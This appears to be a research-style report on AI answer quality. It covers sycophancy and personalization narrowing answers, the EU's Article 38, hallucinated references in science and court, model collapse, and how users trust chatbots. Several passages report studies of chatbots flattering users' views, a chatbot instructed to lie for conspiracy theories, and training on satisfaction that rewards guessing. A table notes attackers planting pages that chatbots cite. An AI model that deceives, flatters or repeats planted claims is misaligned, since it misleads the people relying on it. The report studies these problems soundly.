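People don't easily correct for a slanted search. Leung and Urminsky asked some participants to search a second time about caffeine, and their earlier beliefs predicted their final ones no less strongly than after a single search. The researchers also asked people to consider, before searching, how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This roughly halved the gap between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

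Changing what the system returned was more promising. In one study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. Without knowing it, some used a version instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and others used a version instructed to give a balanced view with pros, cons and several perspectives. Both versions had a limit of about 250 words. People who got the broad answers ended up with a view of aging 0.58 points more positive, and both groups rated their answers about equally useful and relevant. In a study of 193 people, a search engine that alternated ordinary results with results from a balanced search had a similar effect on beliefs about caffeine.

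These studies show that broader answers change what people believe, but not that the new beliefs are more accurate, because the researchers didn't score them against the evidence. The ratings are still encouraging for developers who worry that users would dislike broader answers. In another survey, 84% of 101 people said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button, though people often don't use features they say they want.

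A system can also reword a slanted question before it searches. Leung and Urminsky noticed Microsoft's Bing turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". Bing didn't do this consistently, and slanted searches about caffeine still affected its users' beliefs. The energy advice service could search for both the original question and a neutral version, so that a homeowner who asks about noise still gets an answer about noise.

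An assistant can also present opposing evidence without arguing with the user. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot brought people closer together when it raised more opposing arguments, but Sharma and colleagues' chatbot, which openly opposed users' views, hardly changed how people searched.

Training against sycophancy would tackle the problem earlier. For example, developers could train a model on pairs of conversations in which users hold opposite opinions, and reward it for giving both users the same facts. The experiments on personal quarrels suggest that less agreement can help people, but they did not test a training method. Developers could use the reversed-note check to see whether the training worked.

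### Limits on memory, and the case for personalization

Wang and colleagues tested 13 models with no personal information, with a profile of the user, with memories of past conversations, and with both. The profile covered ten attributes, such as age, job, health and preferences. These are the averages across the 13 models:

| | No personal information | Memories | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
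| Useful options included | 81% | 55% | 43% | 40% |
| Resistance to sycophancy (0 to 100) | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

The omissions also varied with users' gender, age and physical health, which suggests that the models were relying on stereotypes. But the size of the loss is uncertain. A separate statistical analysis in the same paper, based on 200 pairs of users and questions, estimates that a profile cut the share of useful options by only about 5.5 percentage points. The researchers also made the test deliberately hard by adding conversations to the memories that were designed to trigger personalization.

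Asking a model to use personal information sparingly does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues had five models first consider whether they needed the profile and memories to answer. This removed most of the irrelevant references to the user, but the share of useful options rose only from 35% to 43%, compared with 81% for the same models without personal information. In *MemBubble*, asking for diverse answers had little effect, and more random sampling did not close the gap. It is safer to leave a note out of the prompt altogether when it is irrelevant to the question.

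Tan and colleagues also found that memory generally narrowed answers less when the user's history contained more unrelated conversations. A new customer with one stored preference may therefore be more affected than someone who has used the assistant for years.

Switching personalization off also has drawbacks. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a model trained on everyone's averaged preferences suits no one particularly well and serves people with minority preferences worst. A doctor and a patient, for instance, need different explanations of the same diagnosis. Gârbacea cites a benchmark on which personalized models did 15–30% better than others. Treating everyone alike can also narrow opinion. In one study Gârbacea cites, prolonged use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that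 stayed neutral on a contested question.

Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", which sets different limits for different kinds of content. An assistant may freely adapt its tone, format and level of detail. On sensitive subjects and questions of value, it may adapt only if users can see and control how it does so. Factual accuracy and safety information must be the same for everyone. Users should also be able to view, correct and delete what the system has learned about them.

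Gârbacea proposes this but doesn't test it. The proposal also wouldn't stop an assistant from omitting the radiators for one customer while keeping every statement accurate. The energy advice service could prevent this by adding a rule that a customer's profile may change the order and emphasis of an answer, but may not remove a point that could change the decision.

### When widening becomes false balance

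Broader answers can also mislead people by creating false balance. If 19 out of 20 good studies agree but the assistant gives each side a paragraph, a reader may conclude that experts are evenly divided.

Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broader results could expose some people to more misinformation on a subject such as where Barack Obama was born, while diluting it for others. Their caffeine experiments offer little reassurance on this point, since they chose the topic partly because people could believe in either its benefits or its risks. They also point out that someone who wants the Eiffel Tower's opening hours doesn't need its height.

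Most real questions mix facts with values, so the service should sort the parts of a question and treat each part differently:

| Part of the question | Example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | A heat pump delivers more energy as heat than it uses as electricity | State it to everyone. Mention dissent only where it matters, and explain how weak the support for it is |
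| Open question of fact | Whether this house would save money | Give the likely range, what it depends on, and the strength of the evidence for each view |
| Contested value | How much extra to pay to cut emissions | Set out the main considerations in terms their supporters would accept, and leave the choice to the user |

If a homeowner wants a recommendation, the assistant can still give one based on the homeowner's priorities, as long as it names those priorities and explains how a different one would change the advice.

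Someone has to decide which facts are settled. Agreement among specialists with separate evidence and different interests is a better guide than the number of web pages on each side, since many of those pages may be copies. For heat pumps, the specialists might come from independent laboratories, consumer groups and companies that sell gas boilers. The service will sometimes get this wrong, and evidence changes, so it should record its reasons and set a date to review the decision.

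The audit can also detect false balance if it includes questions with settled answers. After a change meant to widen answers, the missing points should appear in answers about contested subjects, while answers to the settled questions should remain as definite as before.

### Article 38 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Its Article 38, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*, requires very large ones to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone from their personal data, for example to predict their interests. A service can count as very large once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU.

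The EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. It is the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply, so Article 38 doesn't yet bind ChatGPT in early December 2026. Google's AI Overviews are part of Google Search, which the EU designated earlier, so there is a good case that the duty already covers them. The duty doesn't cover assistants outside the designated services, such as the energy advice service, which is far too small to qualify.

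It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the duty will cover. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations never involve a web search, and the status of the chat function is still undecided.

In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that using memory across sessions should count as profiling, and that letting people switch it off and use a temporary chat could satisfy Article 38. With memory off, the assistant would still adapt to whatever the user revealed during the conversation, such as a health problem or political views, and it isn't clear how Article 38 applies to that.

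A right to avoid profiling is of little use if people can't find the setting. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues in a complaint about YouTube that Google breaks the law by making the option that doesn't use profiling hard to reach.

Article 38 also addresses only one cause of narrowing, profiling. An answer produced without profiling can still follow the slant of the question or draw on just three sources, and the article does not require it to be balanced. Other parts of the Act may help more, because they require very large services to assess the risks they pose to media pluralism and to give approved researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this access to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by reducing clicks to news sites. From January, researchers should be able to request similar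 data about ChatGPT.

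## Keeping false material out of shared records

A bad answer usually misleads one person, but it can mislead many more if somebody copies it into a record that others rely on. Suppose the energy advice service asks its assistant how long heat pumps last and pastes the reply, including an invented study, into a public guide. A journalist cites the guide in an article, a student copies the reference into a thesis, and a developer's crawler collects all three documents as training data. Fixing the assistant at that point would not correct any of these documents.

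Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*, describe a faulty citation of work by Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse. Google Scholar notified Cabanac in early 2026 that a dental journal had published the citation. The cited title resembled that of one of Cabanac's preprints (papers posted before peer review), but the reference gave the wrong journal and an identifier that did not lead to the preprint. One of the dental paper's authors traced the error to a language model's suggestion. The journal corrected the paper in March, two months after Cabanac reported the error.

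### Two audits of scientific references

References are convenient for measuring hallucination outside the laboratory because a cited work either exists or doesn't. Two large audits in 2026 found a steep rise in invented references, but their totals differ greatly.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led the audit that *The Lancet* published in May. It covered about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an online archive. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains the method. Software looked up the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the reference. If they didn't match, and filters had ruled out harmless differences, the software searched four databases for the cited work. The audit counted a work as fabricated if it appeared in none of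 them, and as an ordinary error if it was real but had the wrong identifier.

The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers affected rose roughly tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 by 2025 and one in 277 by the opening weeks of 2026.

The "12-fold" rise in many news reports refers to a different rate, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers. This rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025, and then to 56.9 in early 2026. It must be a count of references, not papers, since one paper in 277 is only 36 per 10,000.

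Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's news item *International AI-assisted audit*. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fake. Other articles had already cited some of these nonexistent works, and some appeared in systematic reviews, which doctors use to write treatment guidelines.

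Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints and working papers, and from a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central. They searched for references by title instead of identifier and found 95.1% of the titles in two large databases. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched, and searched for those on Google Scholar.

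Some real works fail this test because they are obscure or their titles are garbled. The share of references without a match was fairly steady until late 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, so Zhao and colleagues treat that level as ordinary error and count only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, or about 12,700 hallucinated citations that month. Their total of 146,932 for 2025 assumes the trends continued to the end of the year. The method can't identify which references are false.

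### Why the totals differ so much

Zhao and colleagues' wider coverage of repositories explains only part of the gap. PubMed Central alone accounts for 8,140 of their August figure, twice what Topaz's team found in three years. The papers in Zhao's sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, a difference of about 27 times.

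The *Lancet* audit probably missed many invented references because it left out the 28.5 million references that had no PubMed identifier. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that these exclusions were 23% of the total. An article that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if it carried another publication's identifier.

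Topaz's team also designed their filters to avoid flagging real references as fabricated. About 91% of the references they flagged were fabricated, but they did not measure how many fabricated references they missed. Zhao and colleagues could have overcounted if something besides AI has made references harder to match since 2022, though they consider their figure a lower bound.

Naddaf and Quill provide a third estimate. *Nature* and the company Grounded AI screened about 4,000 publications from 2025, and journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the full sample, about seven times the share in the *Lancet* audit for the same year, and checking more publications by hand would probably have raised it. The *Lancet* total is therefore best read as a minimum. The audit's trend is more reliable than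 its estimate for any single year, because the team used the same method throughout.

AI is very likely the main cause of the rise, although neither audit proves that it wrote any particular reference. In both audits, the steepest increase dates to mid-2024, and Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of language models. But Topaz's team also found signs of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. Two people, for example, were core authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total.

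In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, so removing a few obvious frauds would leave most of the problem in place. Specialists in the technology make the same mistakes. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found hallucinated references in nearly 300 papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference.

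### Invented cases in court

In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

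The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in nearly eight weeks of the fourth. At that pace the fourth quarter would total about 200, though some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts.

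Charlotin counts decisions in which a court dealt with hallucinated material, along with a few in which AI use was only alleged. The count omits invented cases that nobody noticed. There are probably fewer of these than unnoticed invented references in science, because the opposing side in a lawsuit has a strong reason to look up every case. The *Lancet* audit ended in February 2026, before most of the decline in court, so it is too early to conclude that courts have solved a problem that science has not.

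Less visible errors may be replacing the invented cases. Hicks cites a test in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points the client didn't need to give up, or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. The cases are real, so checking that they exist would not reveal the mistake.

### Model collapse

The web is a shared record too, and developers train their models on it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of the pages a crawler can collect contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It ranges from 11.6% on the best-connected sites to 27.5% on those with the fewest important links to them.

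Even accurate AI-generated text can damage later models that learn mainly from it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare content disappears first. If the process continues, the models' output loses most of its variety and no longer resembles the original data.

Suppose that 1 of 1,000 documents about heat pumps mentions a rare fault. A model learns this proportion perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the fault. The chance that none of them does is

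0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37

If the next model trains only on the new documents, there is a 37% chance that it never learns about the fault, and then no later model in the series can learn about it either. Each round carries a similar risk, so the chance that the documents no longer mention the fault rises to about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. A fault mentioned in 100 of the original documents would almost certainly still be mentioned after ten rounds. The rare fact is lost by chance, even though no model in this example makes a false statement or learns badly.

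Keeping the original 1,000 documents in every training set prevents this, because one of them always mentions the fault. Keeping only some of the original data also helped when Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one. The models' predictions of real Wikipedia text got worse, but only slightly when each round's training data included a random 10% of the original text.

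Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested this reply with series of small models trained on children's stories. The error on test stories kept rising when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. They also proved a similar result for a simple linear model. Replacing the data adds the same amount of error in every round. With accumulation, round i adds only 1/i<sup>2</sup> of that amount, so the total added error never exceeds 1.65 times what one round of replacement adds, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65.

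Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where old pages mostly stay up as new ones appear. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the popular fear that future models will be useless rests on unrealistic experiments, and that researchers have used "model collapse" in eight different senses. They still expect models to lose some rare content, though they can't say how much. In one of the 2024 experiments, a model that generated faces stopped producing details such as glasses, even with accumulation.

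### What newer work on collapse adds

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, studied a simplified language model that gets some fresh human text in every round. If a share α of each training set is fresh human text, the rest comes from the previous model, and every set contains n examples, the error eventually settles at

R<sub>∞</sub> = R<sub>0</sub> / (1 − ((n − 1)/n)(1 − α)<sup>2</sup>)

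where R<sub>0</sub> is the error of the first model, which learned only from human text. For large n, the error ends up 6% higher than R<sub>0</sub> if 76% of the text is human, 33% higher if half is, and about five times as high if a tenth is. With no human text it is n times as high. If the training sets keep growing and the human share stays above some fixed minimum, the error shrinks toward zero.

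The 76% figure would match a web where models wrote 24% of the text, but Visokay and colleagues counted pages, including ones that a person wrote and AI only edited. The formula also describes a much simpler system than a commercial chatbot. The theoretical paper *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse even as the human share approaches zero, but only under certain statistical assumptions. Without them, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast.

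Developers also train on model output deliberately. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With larger amounts of data, models trained on a mixture of one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Used alone, textbooks that a model wrote from scratch were worse training data than web text, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. The study covers only one round of training on model output, so it can't show what would happen over many rounds.

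All these studies measure average error or variety. Keeping the original data protects the rare true statement about the heat pump, but it does not remove an invented study already in the collection.

### Three kinds of damage to a record

Hallucination, poisoning and narrowing damage data integrity in different ways, and a check that finds one can miss the others.

| | Hallucination | Data poisoning | Narrowing |
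|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the record | Adds false entries | Adds entries that somebody chose | Leaves true entries out |
| Typical pattern | A few errors scattered across many documents | Many copies of one claim, on a subject the attacker cares about | The same well-known items everywhere |
| How to find it | Look up each entry | Trace where the entry came from, since the attacker may have planted support for it | Compare the record with a list of what it should contain |
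| Repair | Correct or delete the entry | Delete everything from the same origin and block it | Search more widely and add what is missing |

One document can have more than one of these problems. Zhao and colleagues found that real scientists named in hallucinated references had 58.3% more citations on average than those named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers also leaned toward prominent authors. The evidence for this is weaker, but it suggests that people who let a chatbot choose their sources may overlook less famous work. A reference checker would not detect this bias because the references are genuine.

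### Checking references before review

Ordinary review does not reliably catch invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of them get past arXiv's moderators, whose job is not to audit reference lists. They also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions later published in journals, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

Dedicated checks seem to do better. Grounded AI told *Nature* that its tool flags about ten times as many references in submitted manuscripts as in published papers, which suggests that publishers stop many of them. But the company sells the tool, and journals also reject bad manuscripts for other reasons. The 85.3% figure covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't contradict Grounded AI's claim.

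Conferences have also acted on such checks. For ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, a company screened more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for people to examine. About 1,000 manuscripts had flagged citations. The organizers rejected the manuscripts found to contain hallucinated citations but would not say how many there were. ACL 2026, a language technology conference, checked the final versions of accepted papers and found that more than 100 cited nonexistent work.

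A person has to confirm what the software flags. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five free tools on 104 references. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 were invented or had other serious faults.

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
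| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

False alarms matter more in normal use, where invented references are rare. Suppose 27 of 10,000 references are invented, the rate Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central. At the rates in the table, RefChecker would catch 26 of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 others, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct. The true share is probably higher, because the table's rates come from a small test on difficult documents. The *Lancet* audit shows that several layers of filters can make most flags correct, but they miss more invented references.

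Lawyers have an easier task because court decisions have standard citations. Hicks describes a free tool that checks whether a case exists by looking up its citation among more than 18 million. Someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument.

### Sanctions, corrections and labels

arXiv began to penalize authors in 2026. Badalova and Mayr cite a *Nature* news report that researchers who use hallucinated references face a ban from the site, and The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* also mentions the first sanctions. Neither gives any evidence yet that the penalties have reduced invented references, and the arXiv data in Zhao and colleagues' audit end in August 2025.

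A ban may deter some people from posting papers with false references. Before 2023, arXiv authors who cited hallucinated works had published 62% fewer papers than comparable authors, but by 2025 they had largely caught up. People who now post papers often would lose much more from a ban than from a single rejection. A ban will do less to deter someone who plans to post only once, and it depends on arXiv finding the false references.

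The dental journal showed that a correction can take as little as two months, but publishers had acted on only about 45 of the 2,810 papers in the *Lancet* audit. Topaz's team wants publishers to screen what they have already published, and to correct or retract a paper when false references undermine its conclusions. Correcting a paper doesn't automatically fix later papers that copied the false reference. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries created only from other papers' citations, so a researcher who looks up an invented title may find an entry that seems to confirm it.

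Provenance labels could help to stop this copying. Topaz's team proposes that databases such as PubMed attach a note to each paper about the reliability of its references, so that readers and software can detect a problem before reusing a reference. The proposal is sensible, but the audit did not test it. The label would have to record the result of a check on the references. A label stating only that the dental paper's authors had used ChatGPT would not have identified the wrong reference.

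## When people trust AI answers and when they check them

A homeowner who asks a chatbot about heating grants gets no label showing whether anyone has checked the answer. People seldom have time to look up every claim, so they go by cues such as how well the answer reads, how friendly it sounds, whether it has links, whether it fits what they already believe, and how the chatbot has done before. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, reviews the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem. Hallucination, data poisoning and filter bubbles can each defeat all the usual cues:

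| Cue | Hallucination | Data poisoning | Filter bubble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, detailed writing | An invented figure reads as smoothly as a real one | The model restates the planted claim in its own polished style | Good writing hides the gaps |
| Citations | The link works, but the page may not support the claim | The link leads to a real page that the attacker wrote | Every link is accurate, but all the pages are of one kind |
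| Agreement with the reader's beliefs | A plausible guess often matches what people expect | The attacker can choose a claim that people want to hear | The answer feels right because it leaves out what would challenge the reader |
| Past experience | Good answers on common subjects reveal little about rare ones | The chatbot was reliable until someone planted the page | Earlier answers had the same gaps, so nothing seems wrong |

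### Fluency, detail and tone

People tend to treat text that is easy to read as more likely to be true. Psychologists call this the fluency heuristic, as *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) explains. The heuristic is somewhat useful with human speakers, who often hesitate or become vague when they don't know a subject. But a language model can write as smoothly about a grant that doesn't exist as about a real one.

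Precise detail is equally misleading. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper about poetry workshops and environmental change. Claude wrote that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had not measured memory, and Illingworth noticed the error only because he had co-written the paper. He points out that a figure like 27% makes a sentence "feel checked".

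People can, however, tell hallucinations from true answers to some extent. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans a mixture of true and false answers to questions on subjects such as health and law. On a five-point scale, participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate on average than the true ones. But being asked to rate each answer's accuracy may have made them more alert than someone using a chatbot at home.

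In an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, 477 people received false health information from a chatbot and found it more credible when the chatbot was more conversational (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). One false claim was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) also tested tone in *The Decision to Verify*, but they recorded what people did. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose suggested answers were wrong half the time. Some people used a neutral version, and others used a warm one that included emojis and began by calling each question amazing. The warm version roughly doubled the odds that someone would accept a wrong answer.

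The researchers conclude that warmth matters most when the chatbot is wrong. But its estimated effect when the chatbot was right was almost as large and only just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people agree more in both cases. Warmth did not significantly change how many questions people got right. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that politeness helped people resist false answers during a difficult quiz. Warmth, politeness and a conversational style are different, and the evidence doesn't support treating them all as dangerous.

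### Familiar beliefs and past experience

Several ChatGPT users in the chat-chamber experiment accepted false answers that fitted their expectations. Similarly, Yazan and colleagues found that people who considered themselves familiar with the subject of a general knowledge question were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer.

How informative a conversation feels is no better a guide to its accuracy. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower belief, and arguing for the truth gave it no consistent advantage. People who talked to the misleading version found it more informative and reported more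 trust in AI than those who talked to the debunking version. A later correction reversed the effect on belief, and telling the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much less able to mislead people.

Past experience is a useful cue only if people find out when an answer was wrong. Someone who has asked a chatbot 50 questions and never checked an answer knows only that the answers seemed right. Nahar and colleagues cite research suggesting that a run of successes can also make users more tolerant of later errors. In Yazan and colleagues' study, regular users trusted chatbots more, and one said constant use had led them to "kind of blindly trust" ChatGPT.

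### How often people open the sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of the Pew study in which people clicked a source in Google's AI summaries in about 1% of visits. The study recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the type of question and individual habits, but they could not establish that the summaries caused it.

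The 1% figure is slightly uncertain because the researchers tracked only the first three links in each summary. Not clicking a link isn't always a mistake, since someone who wants a shop's opening hours may not need to read further.

People open few links even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. The click rate was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%, yet average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most chatbots. The study is too small to give precise rates, but it shows the same pattern as Pew's data.

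Yazan and colleagues found much more checking. They used a browser extension to record which pages people visited. Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted at least one ordinary website for each of the six questions, and 63 never consulted one. These rates probably overstate everyday checking, because the participants had a "Web Search" button beside the chatbot, received a small bonus for accuracy and had agreed to install the extension.

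Even among these diligent checkers, the chatbot's own links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited. Searching separately is sensible when an attacker may have planted the cited page, although the search may find another of the attacker's pages.

More worryingly, people were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Checking varied mainly from person to person, and people who said they trusted chatbots more checked less. The researchers asked about trust after the questions, so the task may have influenced the replies.

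People's descriptions of their habits did not match the records well. When asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 participants described checking some answers and not others, but only 54 people consulted ordinary websites for some questions and not others. Some of the rest may have checked selectively with other AI tools, but the gap is a reason to prefer records of behavior to surveys.

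People who visited more ordinary websites did not get more questions right, possibly because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading results in web searches. People who consulted other AI tools more often did better overall. But each person did no better on the questions where they used those tools more, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who uses several tools rather than from the tools. The result therefore only weakly supports the researchers' suggestion that people check one AI system with another.

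### Better evidence than a row of links

How often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers about the news and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time.

Links may also be missing when people need them most. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions. Of these overviews, 327 cited no sources, and the rest cited 8.5 on average. Overviews were less likely to cite a source when questions were longer, more complex and riskier.

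Citations are more useful when readers can check them without leaving the page. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a chatbot that made statements about a dataset. Some people saw citations that displayed the relevant data and highlighted any mismatch with the statement, some saw the code behind the analysis, and others saw no explanation. The citations made people most skeptical of incorrect statements, while some people who saw the code could not find the errors in it. The energy advice service could similarly show the sentence from the official scheme page beside each amount and closing date.

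### Warnings and stated uncertainty

General warnings seem to have little effect. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested a disclaimer about a chatbot's uncertain training data on 508 people reading about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The disclaimer didn't significantly change how credible they found the information, and their existing attitudes mattered more. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong didn't reduce trust either.

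That is not surprising, since a warning on every answer doesn't help the reader find the wrong ones. In the same experiment, some people were shown a button to check the chatbot's claim, and nearly half of those with a choice used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Those who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, but offering a check still looks more promising than showing an icon.

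In an experiment cited by Nahar and colleagues, people relied on a language model less when it expressed doubt about an answer with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...". Such phrases are useful only if the model's confidence is lower when its answers are wrong. However, models produce many hallucinations with high confidence, and there is no obvious reason why a model would express doubt about a planted claim that it found on several pages.

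Declining to answer is more honest than hallucinating, but people dislike it. Nahar and colleagues had chatbots decline to answer none, two or four of 18 questions. People were more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals, even though they rated the hallucinations as less accurate than true answers. Satisfaction with a refusal that gave no reason averaged about 1.2 on a five-point scale. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals but made no significant difference when there were four.

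The chatbot's refusals also did not lead people to rate its other answers as more accurate than those of a chatbot that always answered. A developer who trains a model on users' satisfaction could therefore end up rewarding it for guessing. Homeowners might value refusals more if they had lost money by relying on a false answer, but nobody in the experiment had to act on what they read.

### Rejecting correct answers

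People can also trust a chatbot too little. In Yazan and colleagues' study, many people rejected correct answers because they thought the question was too hard for the chatbot. When their rating of a question's difficulty rose by one standard deviation, their odds of accepting a correct answer fell by nearly 80%. The same suspicion helped them reject wrong answers, but it slightly reduced their accuracy overall.

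By contrast, trust in chatbots helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. That result depends on the chatbot being wrong half the time. If it were right on nine questions out of ten, people who trusted it would probably do better overall than those who didn't. Advice to distrust everything a chatbot produces could therefore leave people worse informed.

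Readers may also trust an answer less because of its source. In Greussing and colleagues' second study, 1,059 people judged information about nanoparticles less credible when it came from a chatbot than when it came from a scientist. This is reasonable if scientists are more often right, but it is a mistake when it leads readers to ignore correct information from a chatbot.

People can also distrust genuine evidence. An installer shown a homeowner's photograph of a leaking pipe can claim that AI made it. Legal scholars call the advantage that dishonest people gain from such doubts the "liar's dividend". Looking for odd details in the photograph is unlikely to settle the dispute, since real photographs have odd details too. The original file, its date and an engineer's visit would be better evidence.

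### When a check is worth its cost

Checking every answer wastes time, and checking none lets costly errors through. If a check always catches an error, its average benefit is

error rate × cost of an error − cost of the check

Suppose a wrong answer about a grant costs a homeowner $200, and calling the scheme's office to check takes $4 worth of time. If 5% of answers are wrong, checking saves 0.05 × $200 − $4, or $6 per answer on average. If only 1% are wrong, checking loses $2 per answer. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 2%.

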